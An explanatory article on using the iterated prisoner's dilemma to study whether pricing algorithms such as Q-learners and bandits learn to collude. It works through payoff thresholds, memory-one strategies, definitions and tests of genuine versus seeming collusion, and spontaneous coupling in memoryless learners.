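# The prisoner's dilemma as a test of whether learning algorithms cooperate or collude

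## What is the prisoner's dilemma, and why is it used to study pricing algorithms?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both players end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Two sellers of similar goods can face the same incentives when they choose between a high price and a low one, so economists use the game as a simple model of price competition.

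Researchers now also use the prisoner's dilemma to study pricing algorithms. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues note in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) that a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers already relied on such algorithms by 2015. If two algorithms in the same market learn from the profits they earn, they might come to keep prices high without being told to. To look for this, researchers have learning algorithms play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, often for millions of rounds, and examine how they behave at the end.

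### Two sellers, two prices

Suppose two sellers offer nearly the same product, and each must set a price for the coming week before seeing the other's. Each earns 40 if both charge the high price and 25 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, that seller draws customers away from the other and earns 50, while the other earns 12. The table gives one seller's earnings; the other's follow by symmetry.

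| | Rival charges the high price (cooperates) | Rival charges the low price (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge the high price (cooperate)** | R = 40 | S = 12 |
| **Charge the low price (defect)** | T = 50 | P = 25 |

By convention, T is the temptation to defect, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines a prisoner's dilemma as any game in which T > R > P > S. The numbers come from *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), which used payoffs from earlier laboratory experiments with people and set R to 32, 40 or 48.

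In a single week, a seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the rival charges. If the rival charges the high price, the seller earns 50 at the low price and 40 at the high price. If the rival charges the low price, the seller earns 25 at the low price and 12 at the high price. Game theorists call charging the low price a dominant action because it is the better choice in both cases. The rival can reason the same way, so both sellers charge the low price and earn 25 each, although they would have earned 40 each if both had charged the high price.

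The outcome in which both sellers charge the low price is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. A price above this single-round equilibrium price is called supracompetitive, as the high price is here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument for charging the low price requires each seller to know only its own payoffs, and nothing about the other's payoffs or rationality. This makes the game a demanding test for an algorithm, because two programs that settle on the high price each earn less in every round than they would by charging the low price, given the rival's price in that round.

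Most work on the repeated game also requires that 2R exceed T + S. This ensures that the sellers earn more on average by both keeping prices high than by taking turns undercutting each other. With the payoffs above, taking turns earns each seller an average of 31 a round, compared with 40 when both keep prices high. At R = 32, the difference is only 1 a round.

Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, in their encyclopedia entry for Econlib, illustrate the dilemma with Coca-Cola and Pepsi. Each makes ten million dollars a month if both charge a high price and nine million if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it makes twelve million and its rival makes seven. Dixit and Nalebuff call the high price "cooperation" and the low price "cheating", but they point out that these profits leave out the customers, who generally lose more from the high price than the firms gain. The extra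 money from customers who still buy goes to the firms, but some customers stop buying, and the benefit they lose goes to no one.

This turns the usual moral of the game upside down. In most writing about the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is the outcome worth having, and the research problem is how to get more of it from selfish players: disarmament between hostile states is a standard example. Between sellers, defection is what the rest of society wants. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, write the third party into their definition of collusion. The players must earn more than they would in the single-round equilibrium, and an outsider must be worse off than in that equilibrium. The same learning algorithm, with the same payoffs, may therefore be a success or a problem depending on who stands outside the game. (Whether cooperation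 between sellers amounts to collusion depends on further conditions as well, chiefly on what keeps the prices high.)

### Playing more than once

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, introduced the game in an experiment in January 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners, each invited to confess and incriminate the other, to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford.

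Flood and Dresher had one pair of colleagues play a version with slightly unequal payoffs a hundred times in a row, for pennies. Constant defection would have earned the two players nothing and 50 cents, and constant cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that they finished with 40 cents and 65 cents, far from the equilibrium but also well short of full cooperation. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the idea that people play Nash equilibria. John Nash, who had just defined that equilibrium, disagreed. He wrote to them that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to "one large multimove game", in which a strategy includes reactions to what the other player has done.

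Nash's distinction matters for sellers, who meet the same rivals week after week. If both players know which round is the last, theory still predicts that they will defect in every round. Both defect in the last round because no later round remains in which to punish or reward them. Since they will defect then regardless, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. But if the players do not know when the game will end, a player who defects always risks losing future cooperation. Nash described a strategy for that case, now called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round.

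Grim trigger can hold two sellers at the high price only if they care enough about later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much they care. A payoff in the next round counts for δ times the same payoff now, and a payoff two rounds away counts for δ² times. δ can represent the effect of interest, since money later is worth less than money today, or the probability that there will be another round. Laboratory experiments use the second interpretation and end the game at random with probability 1 − δ after every round.

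Take a seller whose rival plays grim trigger. If the seller always charges the high price, it earns R in every round, and the discounted total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If it undercuts now, it earns T once. From the next round on the rival charges the low price for good, the best reply to which is the low price, so the seller earns P from then on:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

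The high price is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is the one-round gain from undercutting, and the denominator is the drop from what the undercutter earned in that round to what it earns under punishment. With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (50 − 40) / (50 − 25), or 0.4. At δ = 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 400 and undercutting is worth 50 + 225 = 275. At δ = 0.3, keeping the price high is worth about 57 and undercutting about 61, so the high price does not last.

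The threshold falls sharply as R rises. If mutual cooperation yields only 32, undercutting gains 18 instead of 10, and δ must be at least 0.72. If it yields 48, a δ of 0.08 is enough. With Dixit and Nalebuff's cola figures, the threshold is two thirds.

Real sellers can easily meet these thresholds. A firm that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year and changes its price weekly has a δ of about 0.998 from one price to the next, and a program that reprices several times a day has a δ even closer to 1. Impatience alone will seldom stop such sellers from sustaining a high price, but difficulty detecting undercutting can, because a seller cannot punish a price cut it does not notice. Econlib's entry gives the example that rivals can easily watch each other's prices but not features such as repair warranties.

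The threshold shows when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not whether players will reach it, which explains much of the interest in experiments. Two sellers who both charge the low price in every round are also in equilibrium, at any δ, since neither gains by raising its price alone. Above the threshold, the theory allows both outcomes and many mixtures of them. To find out which one a pair of learning algorithms reaches, researchers have to run the algorithms or analyse how they learn.

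### Strategies with a memory of one round

Grim trigger, as Nash described it, depends on the whole history of play. A computer program needs a finite record, which is usually just the last round. With two players and two actions each, that round has four possible outcomes, so a complete strategy consists of an opening move and a response to each outcome. The table lists the strategies that matter most for algorithms, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

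| Strategy | Both cooperated | I cooperated, rival defected | I defected, rival cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov) | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the rival's last action. The one-round form of grim trigger defects if either player defected in the last round, so once it defects, it keeps defecting. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects if they differed. This is the same as repeating an action that earned one of the two better payoffs, T or R, and changing an action that earned P or S, which is where the name comes from.

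The three retaliating strategies look identical as long as both sellers charge the high price, but they lead to different results after one seller charges the low price. Suppose two sellers follow the same strategy and one of them accidentally charges the low price once, earning 50 while the other earns 12.

After one seller undercuts the other, grim trigger has both charge the low price permanently and earn 25 a round. Under tit-for-tat, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns undercutting. One earns 50 and the other 12 each round, for an average of 31 each. Win-stay, lose-shift is the only one of the three that punishes an undercut and then returns both sellers to the high price. Because their actions differed, both charge the low price for one round and earn 25. Their actions now match, so both go back to the high price and earn 40.

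A single round of punishment deters undercutting less than endless punishment does. A seller who undercuts a win-stay, lose-shift rival earns T and then P before cooperation resumes, whereas keeping the price high would earn R in both rounds. Undercutting brings no gain only if the discount factor δ is at least (T − R) / (R − P), which is 0.67 with the standard payoffs, compared with 0.4 for grim trigger. When R is 32, the formula gives 2.6, which is higher than any possible discount factor, so win-stay, lose-shift cannot be an equilibrium, although grim trigger still can.

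Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, tested all sixteen possible lists of four instructions. A list passes if a player facing an opponent who uses it can do no better than to use it too, whatever happened in the last round. Over a range of discount factors, only three pass: always defect, grim trigger when the discount factor is above a threshold, and win-stay, lose-shift when it is above a separate threshold.

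Tit-for-tat, the most famous strategy since the political scientist Robert Axelrod popularised it, is not among them. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they then take turns defecting and earn an average of 31 each. Either player could end this by letting one defection pass, and both would go back to earning 40. A reasonably patient player would therefore rather forgive than follow the strategy. A player too impatient to forgive (δ below about 0.36) would undercut even without a mistake to respond to.

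### How an algorithm learns to play

The algorithms that researchers study would have to learn any of these strategies, because none is programmed in. They start with arbitrary estimates of what each action is worth and revise them as payoffs come in. Most studies use Q-learning, a simple rule whose principles underlie many elaborate learning systems.

A Q-learner keeps a table with one row for each situation it can distinguish and one column for each action. With a memory of one round there are four rows and two columns. Each cell holds the current estimate of the discounted payoff, over the long run, of taking that action in that situation. After a round the algorithm changes a single cell, the one for the situation it was in and the action it took:

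new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff just received + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new payoff moves the estimate. The term in δ gives the rule some foresight by crediting an action with the value of the situation it led to, in addition to the money it earned.

Suppose a seller's algorithm has reached the following invented estimates part-way through learning, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and α = 0.15. For comparison, earning 40 for ever is worth 400 at this discount factor, and earning 25 for ever is worth 250.

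| Last round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting | Higher-rated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 338 | 340 | Defect |
| I cooperated, rival defected | 270 | 285 | Defect |
| I defected, rival cooperated | 290 | 300 | Defect |
| Both defected | 275 | 260 | Cooperate |

Both sellers charged the high price last time. The algorithm rates defection slightly higher in that situation, so it charges the low price, while the rival stays high. It earns 50, the largest payoff in the game. The situation is now "I defected, rival cooperated", where its best estimate is 300. The update is

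0.85 × 340 + 0.15 × (50 + 0.9 × 300) = 289 + 48 = 337.

The estimate for defecting fell from 340 to 337, even though the defection earned the highest possible payoff for a single round, because it led to a situation with a low value. After mutual cooperation, the algorithm now rates cooperating, at 338, above defecting. With that change, the four actions in the last column are C, D, D, C, which is the strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. Researchers identify a learned strategy in this way, by taking the higher-rated action in each row.

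An algorithm that always took the action it rated best might never discover that its estimates were wrong, because it would stop collecting evidence about the alternative. Hence exploration. Under the most common scheme, epsilon-greedy, the algorithm takes its best-rated action with probability 1 − ε and picks at random with probability ε. (With two actions, half of the random picks land on the best-rated action anyway, so it departs from that action with probability ε/2. Bertrand and colleagues use ε for the probability of departing itself, so their values are not directly comparable.)

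Exploration can fade or continue indefinitely. Kasberger and colleagues let it shrink exponentially over time, so that play eventually becomes predictable. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, keep it constant, arguing that a seller in a changing market would want its software to keep experimenting. Because their algorithms never settle permanently, Meylahn and Schäfer measure how much time the pair spends in each strategy.

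When one player in a game explores, it also disturbs the other. A rival that is undercut cannot tell whether the lower price is an experiment or an attack. Q-learning was designed for a single learner in an environment with fixed rules, and it would find the best reply to a rival with a fixed strategy. When two Q-learners play each other, however, each changes the conditions under which the other learns. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) stress in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that no guarantee of convergence carries over to this case.

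They study a Q-learner with no memory of past play. Its table has a single row, with one estimate for the high price and one for the low. Such an algorithm cannot carry out the retaliating strategies above because it cannot record that the rival undercut it. Always defecting is then the only equilibrium. If two memoryless algorithms still spend much of their time at the high price, the threat of punishment cannot explain it. The literature therefore distinguishes memoryless from memory-one learners throughout, and results for one kind do not transfer to the other.

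Bandit algorithms are simpler still. They are named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because they address the problem of a gambler who faces several machines with unknown odds and must divide a limited number of pulls between trying them out and playing the one that has paid best. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) study bandits as pricing agents that have no information that they are in a game. Each agent tracks its average payoff from each price so far, and neither observes the other's prices or profits.

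Designers judge such algorithms by their regret, the payoff lost compared with playing the best single action throughout. The standard guarantees of low regret assume that each machine's odds stay fixed, which is not the case when a rival is also learning.

The argument from dominance does not settle what a bandit will do. Suppose two sellers have played twelve rounds: five with both at the high price, five with both at the low price, and two in which one undercut the other, once each. Either seller's average from the high price is (5 × 40 + 12) / 6, or about 35, and its average from the low price is (50 + 5 × 25) / 6, or about 29. The high price looks better to the bandit, although the low price earns more in every round if the rival's choice is held fixed. This is because the bandit compares averages over different rounds, and when the sellers happen to move together, its high prices mostly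 meet high prices and its low prices mostly meet low ones. If the sellers had moved independently, the low price would have had the higher average.

### Why so small a game, and what it omits

The game is appealing because it keeps the main conflict in price competition, between what is most profitable for each seller and what is most profitable for both together. It leaves out nearly everything else, including the fact that real sellers can choose from more than two prices.

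The main advantage of the prisoner's dilemma is that researchers can see what an algorithm has learned. In richer pricing simulations, as Kasberger and colleagues observe, researchers can watch prices fall after an undercut and then recover, but have difficulty describing the strategies that produce this pattern. If two sellers can each choose from a hundred prices, a memory-one strategy, which looks back only one round, needs an instruction for each of 10,000 possible last rounds. With two prices it needs four. There are then sixteen such strategies and 256 possible pairs, few enough to sort every run of a simulation by the pair it ended in. This advantage shrinks quickly as memory grows, because a strategy that looks back two rounds needs sixteen instructions and one that looks back three needs 64.

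Even so, the learning process is hard to analyse. Meylahn and Schäfer call the game with one-round memory the benchmark case, but they find a complete mathematical analysis of it infeasible when the algorithms never stop exploring, so they use approximations and check them by simulation. Theorists who want exact results mostly restrict the learners further, by removing their memory or by replacing random updates with average ones. Proofs would be even harder for a larger game.

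The prisoner's dilemma is also useful because people have played it in laboratories for decades. Kasberger and colleagues argue that a claim about how cooperative algorithms are means little without a human benchmark, and the game lets researchers compare algorithms with people at the same payoffs and discount factors. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many such experiments and found that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium. An earlier experiment by the same two economists found that when it cannot be one, cooperation dwindles as players gain experience. The threshold derived above therefore helps predict human behaviour, which is a reason to ask whether it also helps predict how algorithms behave.

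The prisoner's dilemma has two sellers choosing between two prices. Real markets have many prices and often many firms, and whether each result still holds there is an open question. In the standard version, the sellers have identical costs and their payoffs never vary, so a seller that remembers only the last round can tell whether a rival's discount or weak demand reduced its profit. The sellers set prices simultaneously and face the same rival forever, and no new competitor enters when prices are high. They also can't choose their own software, whereas a real firm could switch to a program that exploits its rival's.

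Not every contest over prices is a prisoner's dilemma. The economics textbook CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand* gives an example in which three firms earn 60 each at the high price and 24 each at the low one, while a firm that alone undercuts the other two earns 72. This is a prisoner's dilemma because a firm earns more by undercutting than by keeping the high price with the others. But if only two firms shared the same market, each would earn 90 at the high price, so neither would gain by undercutting the other to earn 72. They would only need to coordinate on the high price, and could keep it without threatening to punish undercutting. Modeling a market as a prisoner's dilemma therefore assumes that a firm gains by undercutting, and whether that is true of a particular market is an empirical question.

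Finally, the payoffs show what each seller earned but not why. Two sellers may each earn 40 every round because each would retaliate if the other undercut it, or because neither has yet learned that undercutting is more profitable. In both cases, the sellers earn the same profits and their customers pay the same prices.

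## When does cooperation between algorithms count as collusion?

Researchers define collusion between algorithms in two ways. Under the outcome definition, any lasting price above the competitive level counts as collusion, however the algorithms arrived at it. Under the strategy definition, such a price counts as collusion only if the algorithms sustain it by rewarding each other for charging it and punishing each other for undercutting.

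*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) uses the outcome definition, under which learning algorithms collude when they produce prices above the single-round equilibrium without being programmed to. The paper classes this as a form of tacit collusion, which the OECD describes as anti-competitive coordination that firms maintain without an explicit agreement, by recognising their interdependence. The last part of that description does not fit memoryless algorithms well, because they cannot recognise that they depend on a rival.

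In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) defines collusion by the strategies firms use. Firms collude when the price each charges now affects what its rivals charge later, so that rivals respond to high prices with high prices and retaliate against low ones. He argues that high prices alone are not collusion, since firms could also get them by persuading a government to impose a price floor. He compares collusion to a contract that no court enforces. The penalty must therefore be severe enough to make undercutting unprofitable, and credible, meaning that the other firms would find it in their own interest to carry it out.

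Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, adopt this definition and call collusion that meets it genuine. They call a high price spurious if the algorithms keep it only because they are missing a chance to earn more. Other researchers call such outcomes "seemingly collusive". The clearest cases are those in which punishment cannot be what keeps the price high, because the algorithms have no memory or because their discount factor is so low that a later punishment hardly counts.

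### Two pairs with the same prices

Suppose that two pairs of algorithms have each played 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs of 50, 40, 25 and 12. In each pair, both sellers charged the low price for the first 100 rounds, then happened to try the high price in the same round and have charged it ever since. Both pairs have cooperated in 90 per cent of rounds, earned the same profits and charged their customers the same amount, so both collude under the outcome definition.

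The first pair of sellers has learned grim trigger. The second pair is memoryless, and each seller keeps only a running estimate of what each price earns in a round. The estimate for the high price is 40. The estimate for the low price is 25, because each seller has charged it only when its rival did too. The low price would earn 50 against a rival charging the high price, but neither seller has tried that, and both have stopped exploring.

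We then stop the learning, force one seller in each pair to charge the low price in round 1,001, and let play continue. The table shows what the undercutter and its rival earn.

| Round | Grim trigger: undercutter, rival | Memoryless: undercutter, rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| 1,001 (forced undercut) | 50, 12 | 50, 12 |
| 1,002 | 25, 25 | 40, 40 |
| Every later round | 25, 25 | 40, 40 |

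As before, undercutting a grim-trigger rival at δ = 0.9 is worth 275, while keeping the price high is worth 400. The punishment is credible because the low price is each seller's best reply once punishment begins. In the memoryless pair, a single undercut is worth 410, and undercutting in every round would be worth 500. Therefore, only the grim-trigger pair colludes under the strategy definition.

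Yet the first pair loses its high price permanently, while the second recovers at once. Genuine collusion withstands a seller that looks for extra profit, because undercutting is unprofitable, but it may not withstand an accidental defection. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) notes that some people may want to define collusion so that it must also survive a single defection. Grim trigger would then not qualify, and win-stay, lose-shift would be the only collusive equilibrium between sellers that remember one round.

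### Forcing a deviation

The experiment in the table is the best-known test for genuine collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) forced one of two trained algorithms to cut its price and reported punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation.

It separates the two invented pairs easily, but den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair that it misclassifies. Seller 1 charges the low price only if it alone did so in the last round. Seller 2 charges the low price only if seller 1 alone did so. When seller 1 undercuts, both charge the low price for one round and then return to the high price, just as two win-stay, lose-shift players would. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, seller 1 gains 10 and then loses 15 a round later, a loss worth 13.5 after discounting, so undercutting does not pay. But seller 1 never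 retaliates when seller 2 undercuts. Seller 2 could earn 50 in every round by always charging the low price, so no threat is keeping its price high.

In 64 pairs of one-round strategies, both sellers keep cooperating once they have started. In ten of these, a forced undercut by seller 1 leads seller 2 to charge the low price, leaves seller 1 worse off at δ = 0.9, and ends with both sellers back at the high price. Only one of the ten pairs (win-stay, lose-shift against itself) consists of strategies that are best responses to each other in every situation. The other nine don't meet this condition, and forcing seller 2 to undercut as well reveals this for seven of them.

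The test can also miss collusion. Two grim-trigger sellers never go back to the high price after one of them cuts its price, so a researcher who looks for a recovery would not find one.

A return to cooperation after a disturbance is weak evidence of collusion, because two fixed strategies with a memory of one round can only move among four situations and must end up repeating some pattern. Two win-stay, lose-shift players reach mutual cooperation from all four, so they return to it after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, found that about nine in ten trained pairs in a fifteen-price game likewise had only one pattern to return to, and that rivals cut their prices even after a forced price increase. They take this as evidence against a punishment mechanism. Calvano and colleagues had described the response to price increases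 as puzzling but still compatible with genuine collusion, because grim trigger also punishes departures in both directions. The win-stay, lose-shift pair supports their view, since it always recovers and yet undercutting it is unprofitable if the sellers are patient. Whether deviating is profitable is therefore better evidence of collusion than whether rivals respond to price increases as well as cuts.

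Researchers also have to decide whether the algorithms keep learning during the test. Suppose the memoryless sellers do, with a learning rate of α = 0.15. One undercut lowers the rival's estimate for the high price from 40 to 35.8, still well above its estimate of 25 for the low price. Five undercuts in a row lower it to about 24, and the rival switches to the low price. The rival has only learned that the high price now earns less than the low one, although the switch looks like retaliation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso avoid this problem by freezing the strategies before the test. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, add a comparison by recording how untrained algorithms react to the same price cuts, since even arbitrary strategies sometimes produce a pattern that resembles punishment.

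### Looking for a better reply

Another test is whether each seller's strategy is a best response to the other's. Researchers can hold the rival's strategy fixed, calculate the most the seller could earn against it, and compare that with what the seller earns now. At δ = 0.9, a grim-trigger seller facing another grim-trigger seller earns 400, which is the maximum. Each memoryless seller also earns 400 but could earn 500 with a different strategy.

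In the prisoner's dilemma, this check is directly relevant to the strategy definition because the low price always earns more in the current round. Charging the high price can therefore be a best response only if undercutting would reduce the seller's later profit. So if high prices are mutual best responses, they must depend on how the rival would react. This isn't true in every market, since in CORE Econ's two-firm example undercutting brings no immediate gain.

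The result depends on which deviations the researchers check. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the rival answers an undercut with one round at the low price, then returns to the high price whatever happens. Keeping the price high is worth 60 to a seller over the two rounds. Undercutting once and immediately raising the price again earns 50 and then 12, worth 56. But undercutting and staying at the low price during the punishment earns 50 and then 25, worth 62.5. A researcher who checked only the first deviation would wrongly conclude that the punishment deters undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar gap in their pricing game, where a one-round undercut seldom raised profits but the best available plan raised them by 17.5 per cent on average.

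Researchers have to judge how large a missed profit must be to count. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied a different learning algorithm and found that one-period deviations were unprofitable in 36 per cent of simulations. In the others, the profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent. A strict test would classify the high prices in those simulations as seeming collusion, although a real firm might never notice so small an opportunity.

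den Boer and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that firms choose algorithms and not strategies. Two strategies may be best responses to each other among all those that look back one round, while either firm would earn more by installing different software. They found that a firm facing a Q-learner could often do better with a bandit algorithm. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* goes further. For the results to hold, competitors must commit to the same Q-learning algorithm with the same settings and start it at the same moment, which suggests that they would need an explicit cartel agreement.

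### Changing partners

Researchers can also match algorithms from different trained pairs, much as economists compare people who keep the same partner with people who meet strangers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso swap algorithms' partners in this way to distinguish a strategy that an algorithm carries to new partners from a convention that works only within its original pair. In their game, most of the coordination disappeared when they changed the partners.

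Such a collapse does not rule out genuine collusion. Harrington says that a collusive strategy is worth adopting only if the other firms have adopted it too. Two grim-trigger sellers from different pairs will keep the high price if they start from a round of mutual cooperation, but will charge the low price forever if they start from any other round. With many prices to choose from, two pairs might settle on different high prices, and each seller would then treat its new partner's usual price as a deviation.

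Success with a new partner does not prove that collusion is genuine either. The memoryless sellers would keep the high price with any partner trained in the same way, because they ignore what the partner does. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022), algorithms generally coordinated badly with new partners, but when the researchers restricted what each algorithm could observe, prices with a new partner were almost the same as in training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain that each algorithm could then observe only its own last price, so it could not detect or punish an undercut. Changing partners is therefore a better test of whether high prices would survive the arrival of a new competitor than of whether punishment sustains them.

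### Why the definition matters

The main argument for the outcome definition is that buyers pay the same in both cases. The definition also requires no knowledge of the sellers' strategies, only their prices and a competitive price to compare them with. In a simulation, researchers can calculate the competitive price because they chose the costs and the demand. Bichler and colleagues note that this information is typically unavailable in studies of real markets.

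The argument for the strategy definition is that a seller's search for more profit tends to end seeming collusion and preserve the genuine kind. Bertrand and colleagues contrast retaliation in equilibrium, which withstands a deviation by one player, with cooperation between algorithms of limited memory, which can arise without any credible deterrent. If one of the memoryless sellers switched to software that learned better, it would discover that undercutting earns 50, and its rival would eventually lower its price too. In the grim-trigger pair, better software would still find the high price more profitable. Seeming collusion may still last a long time, because a seller whose earnings have risen from 25 to 40 has little reason to replace its software.

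The two kinds also call for different remedies. Harrington proposes banning pricing rules that reward and punish rivals. Regulators could enforce the ban by reading an algorithm's code or by feeding it prices and watching how it responds. In a game with two prices, he would prohibit any rule that depends on the rival's past prices, although he does not suggest so broad a ban for real markets. This would outlaw the grim-trigger pair but not the memoryless pair, whose rules already comply. Sivachandran and Paleja also target the threat of punishment, and they object that audits after the fact detect collusion without preventing it.

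The remedy for seeming collusion is better learning. Calvano and colleagues suggest more random exploration, or algorithms that update their estimates for all prices at once. Neither change would reliably prevent genuine collusion, which patient algorithms with a memory still learned in the researchers' simulations.

A regulator could also try to address both kinds together. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes an approach by Hartline and colleagues in which a regulator might require firms to use a type of algorithm that provably reaches the single-round equilibrium. Conjeaud and colleagues contrast this with Harrington's proposal because Hartline's group would test for collusion by statistically analyzing an algorithm's output. Competition law currently uses neither definition, since its test is whether the firms made an agreement.

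## Can Q-learners with no memory of past play end up cooperating?

Q-learners without memory can cooperate for long stretches, although always defecting is their only equilibrium. Whether a pair cooperates, and for how long, depends on the payoffs, how often the algorithms explore, and how much a single payoff changes their estimates.

Researchers once had good reason to expect that Q-learners with no memory of past play would only defect. Waltman and Kaymak (2006) set out the argument in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*. If two Q-learners stop changing their strategies, each faces a fixed opponent. Q-learning finds the best reply to a fixed opponent, which is to defect, so if the pair settles at all, it should settle on mutual defection. Consistent with this, the memoryless learners in a 1996 experiment by Sandholm and Crites always ended up defecting.

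Waltman and Kaymak doubted the argument because their own simulated firms, which used Q-learning to choose how much to produce, generally learned to collude, though seldom fully, with no way to punish or communicate (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008). In the 2006 report, they proved that memoryless Q-learners can also cooperate almost all the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Economists had already seen something similar in models of people, such as the aspiration-based learning studied by Karandikar and co-authors (1998), in which a player keeps repeating an action as long as its payoff is at least what the player has come to expect.

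Even so, cooperation between such learners was still considered hard to achieve. Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues (2017) start from that difficulty in *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game* and look for payoffs and settings that make cooperation easier.

### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza explain how two memoryless learners can keep returning to the high price. They call the mechanism spontaneous coupling because the learners' estimates move together even though each learner explores independently.

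In the running example, suppose α = 0.05 and both sellers are cooperating, with estimates of 40 for the high price and 39.8 for the low one. To keep the arithmetic short, let δ = 0, so the estimates refer to a single round. In round 1, seller A happens to try the low price. Neither seller explores after that, and the table gives each seller's estimates at the end of the round.

| Round | A's action | B's action | A's estimates (high price, low price) | B's estimates (high price, low price) |
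|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect (experiment) | Cooperate | 40.0, 40.3 | 38.6, 39.8 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 40.0, 39.5 | 38.6, 39.1 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | 38.6, 39.5 | 38.6, 39.6 |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | 38.6, 38.8 | 38.6, 38.9 |
| 5 | Defect | Defect | 38.6, 38.1 | 38.6, 38.2 |
| 6 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 38.7, 38.1 | 38.7, 38.2 |

A earns 50 from its experiment, which lifts its estimate for the low price above its estimate for the high one. B earns only 12 in the same round, so its estimate for the high price drops and it switches as well. Both sellers now charge the low price and earn 25, far less than their estimates predicted, so their estimates for that price fall quickly. Their estimates for the high price hardly move, because a Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken. By the end of round 5, both sellers have a lower estimate for the low price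 than for the high one, and they go back to cooperating.

The sellers return to the high price because of an outdated estimate. That estimate, 38.6, reflects what the high price earned while the rival was also charging it. A seller that raised its price alone in round 4 would have earned 12, but neither tried. Because both return to the high price in the same round, neither learns how little it earns when the rival's price is low. The estimate for the high price then climbs back towards 40. Each later experiment with the low price adds about 0.6 to the low price's estimate, until one seller switches again and the cycle repeats.

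The pair never settles, so the argument that a settled pair must defect does not apply. Each seller compares what it earned from the two prices in different rounds, and its rival's behavior changed between those rounds.

B switches in round 2 because the high price has just earned less than B's estimate. It would have done the same if demand had collapsed, so the switch is not retaliation. The mechanism works at δ = 0, and a higher δ does not help it. A memoryless algorithm is always in the same state, so the term for future earnings in its update is the same whichever price it charged.

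### How much exploration prevents it

Banchio and Mantegazza study a game in which two players each hold two dollars and may put them into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. The payoffs are T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g. As g rises, cooperating becomes more attractive, but defecting remains the better action in every round.

The simulations covered eleven values of g, with 100 runs of 100,000 rounds at each, using ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9. The pairs settled on mutual defection only when g was low. At higher values they mostly cooperated, with short spells of mutual defection at irregular intervals. In a plotted run at g = 1.8, the estimate for cooperating is above the estimate for defecting most of the time, and when it occasionally drops below, it soon rises above it again.

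To find out when this happens, Banchio and Mantegazza replace the random updates with average ones. They let the rounds come faster and each payoff move the estimates less, until the estimates follow smooth equations. In those equations, both learners always end up rating defection higher if

ε ≥ 1 − √((2 − g) / g).

Below this threshold, the algorithms can end up either defecting or cooperating. At g = 1.8 the threshold is 1 − √(0.2 / 1.8), or 0.67, so defection is certain only if the algorithms pick at random in more than about two thirds of rounds. Studies of Q-learning in games usually set ε at 0.1 or less. At g = 1.1 the threshold is 1 − √(0.9 / 1.1), or about 0.095. The simulations used an ε of 0.1, just above that, which is consistent with the defection they produced at low g.

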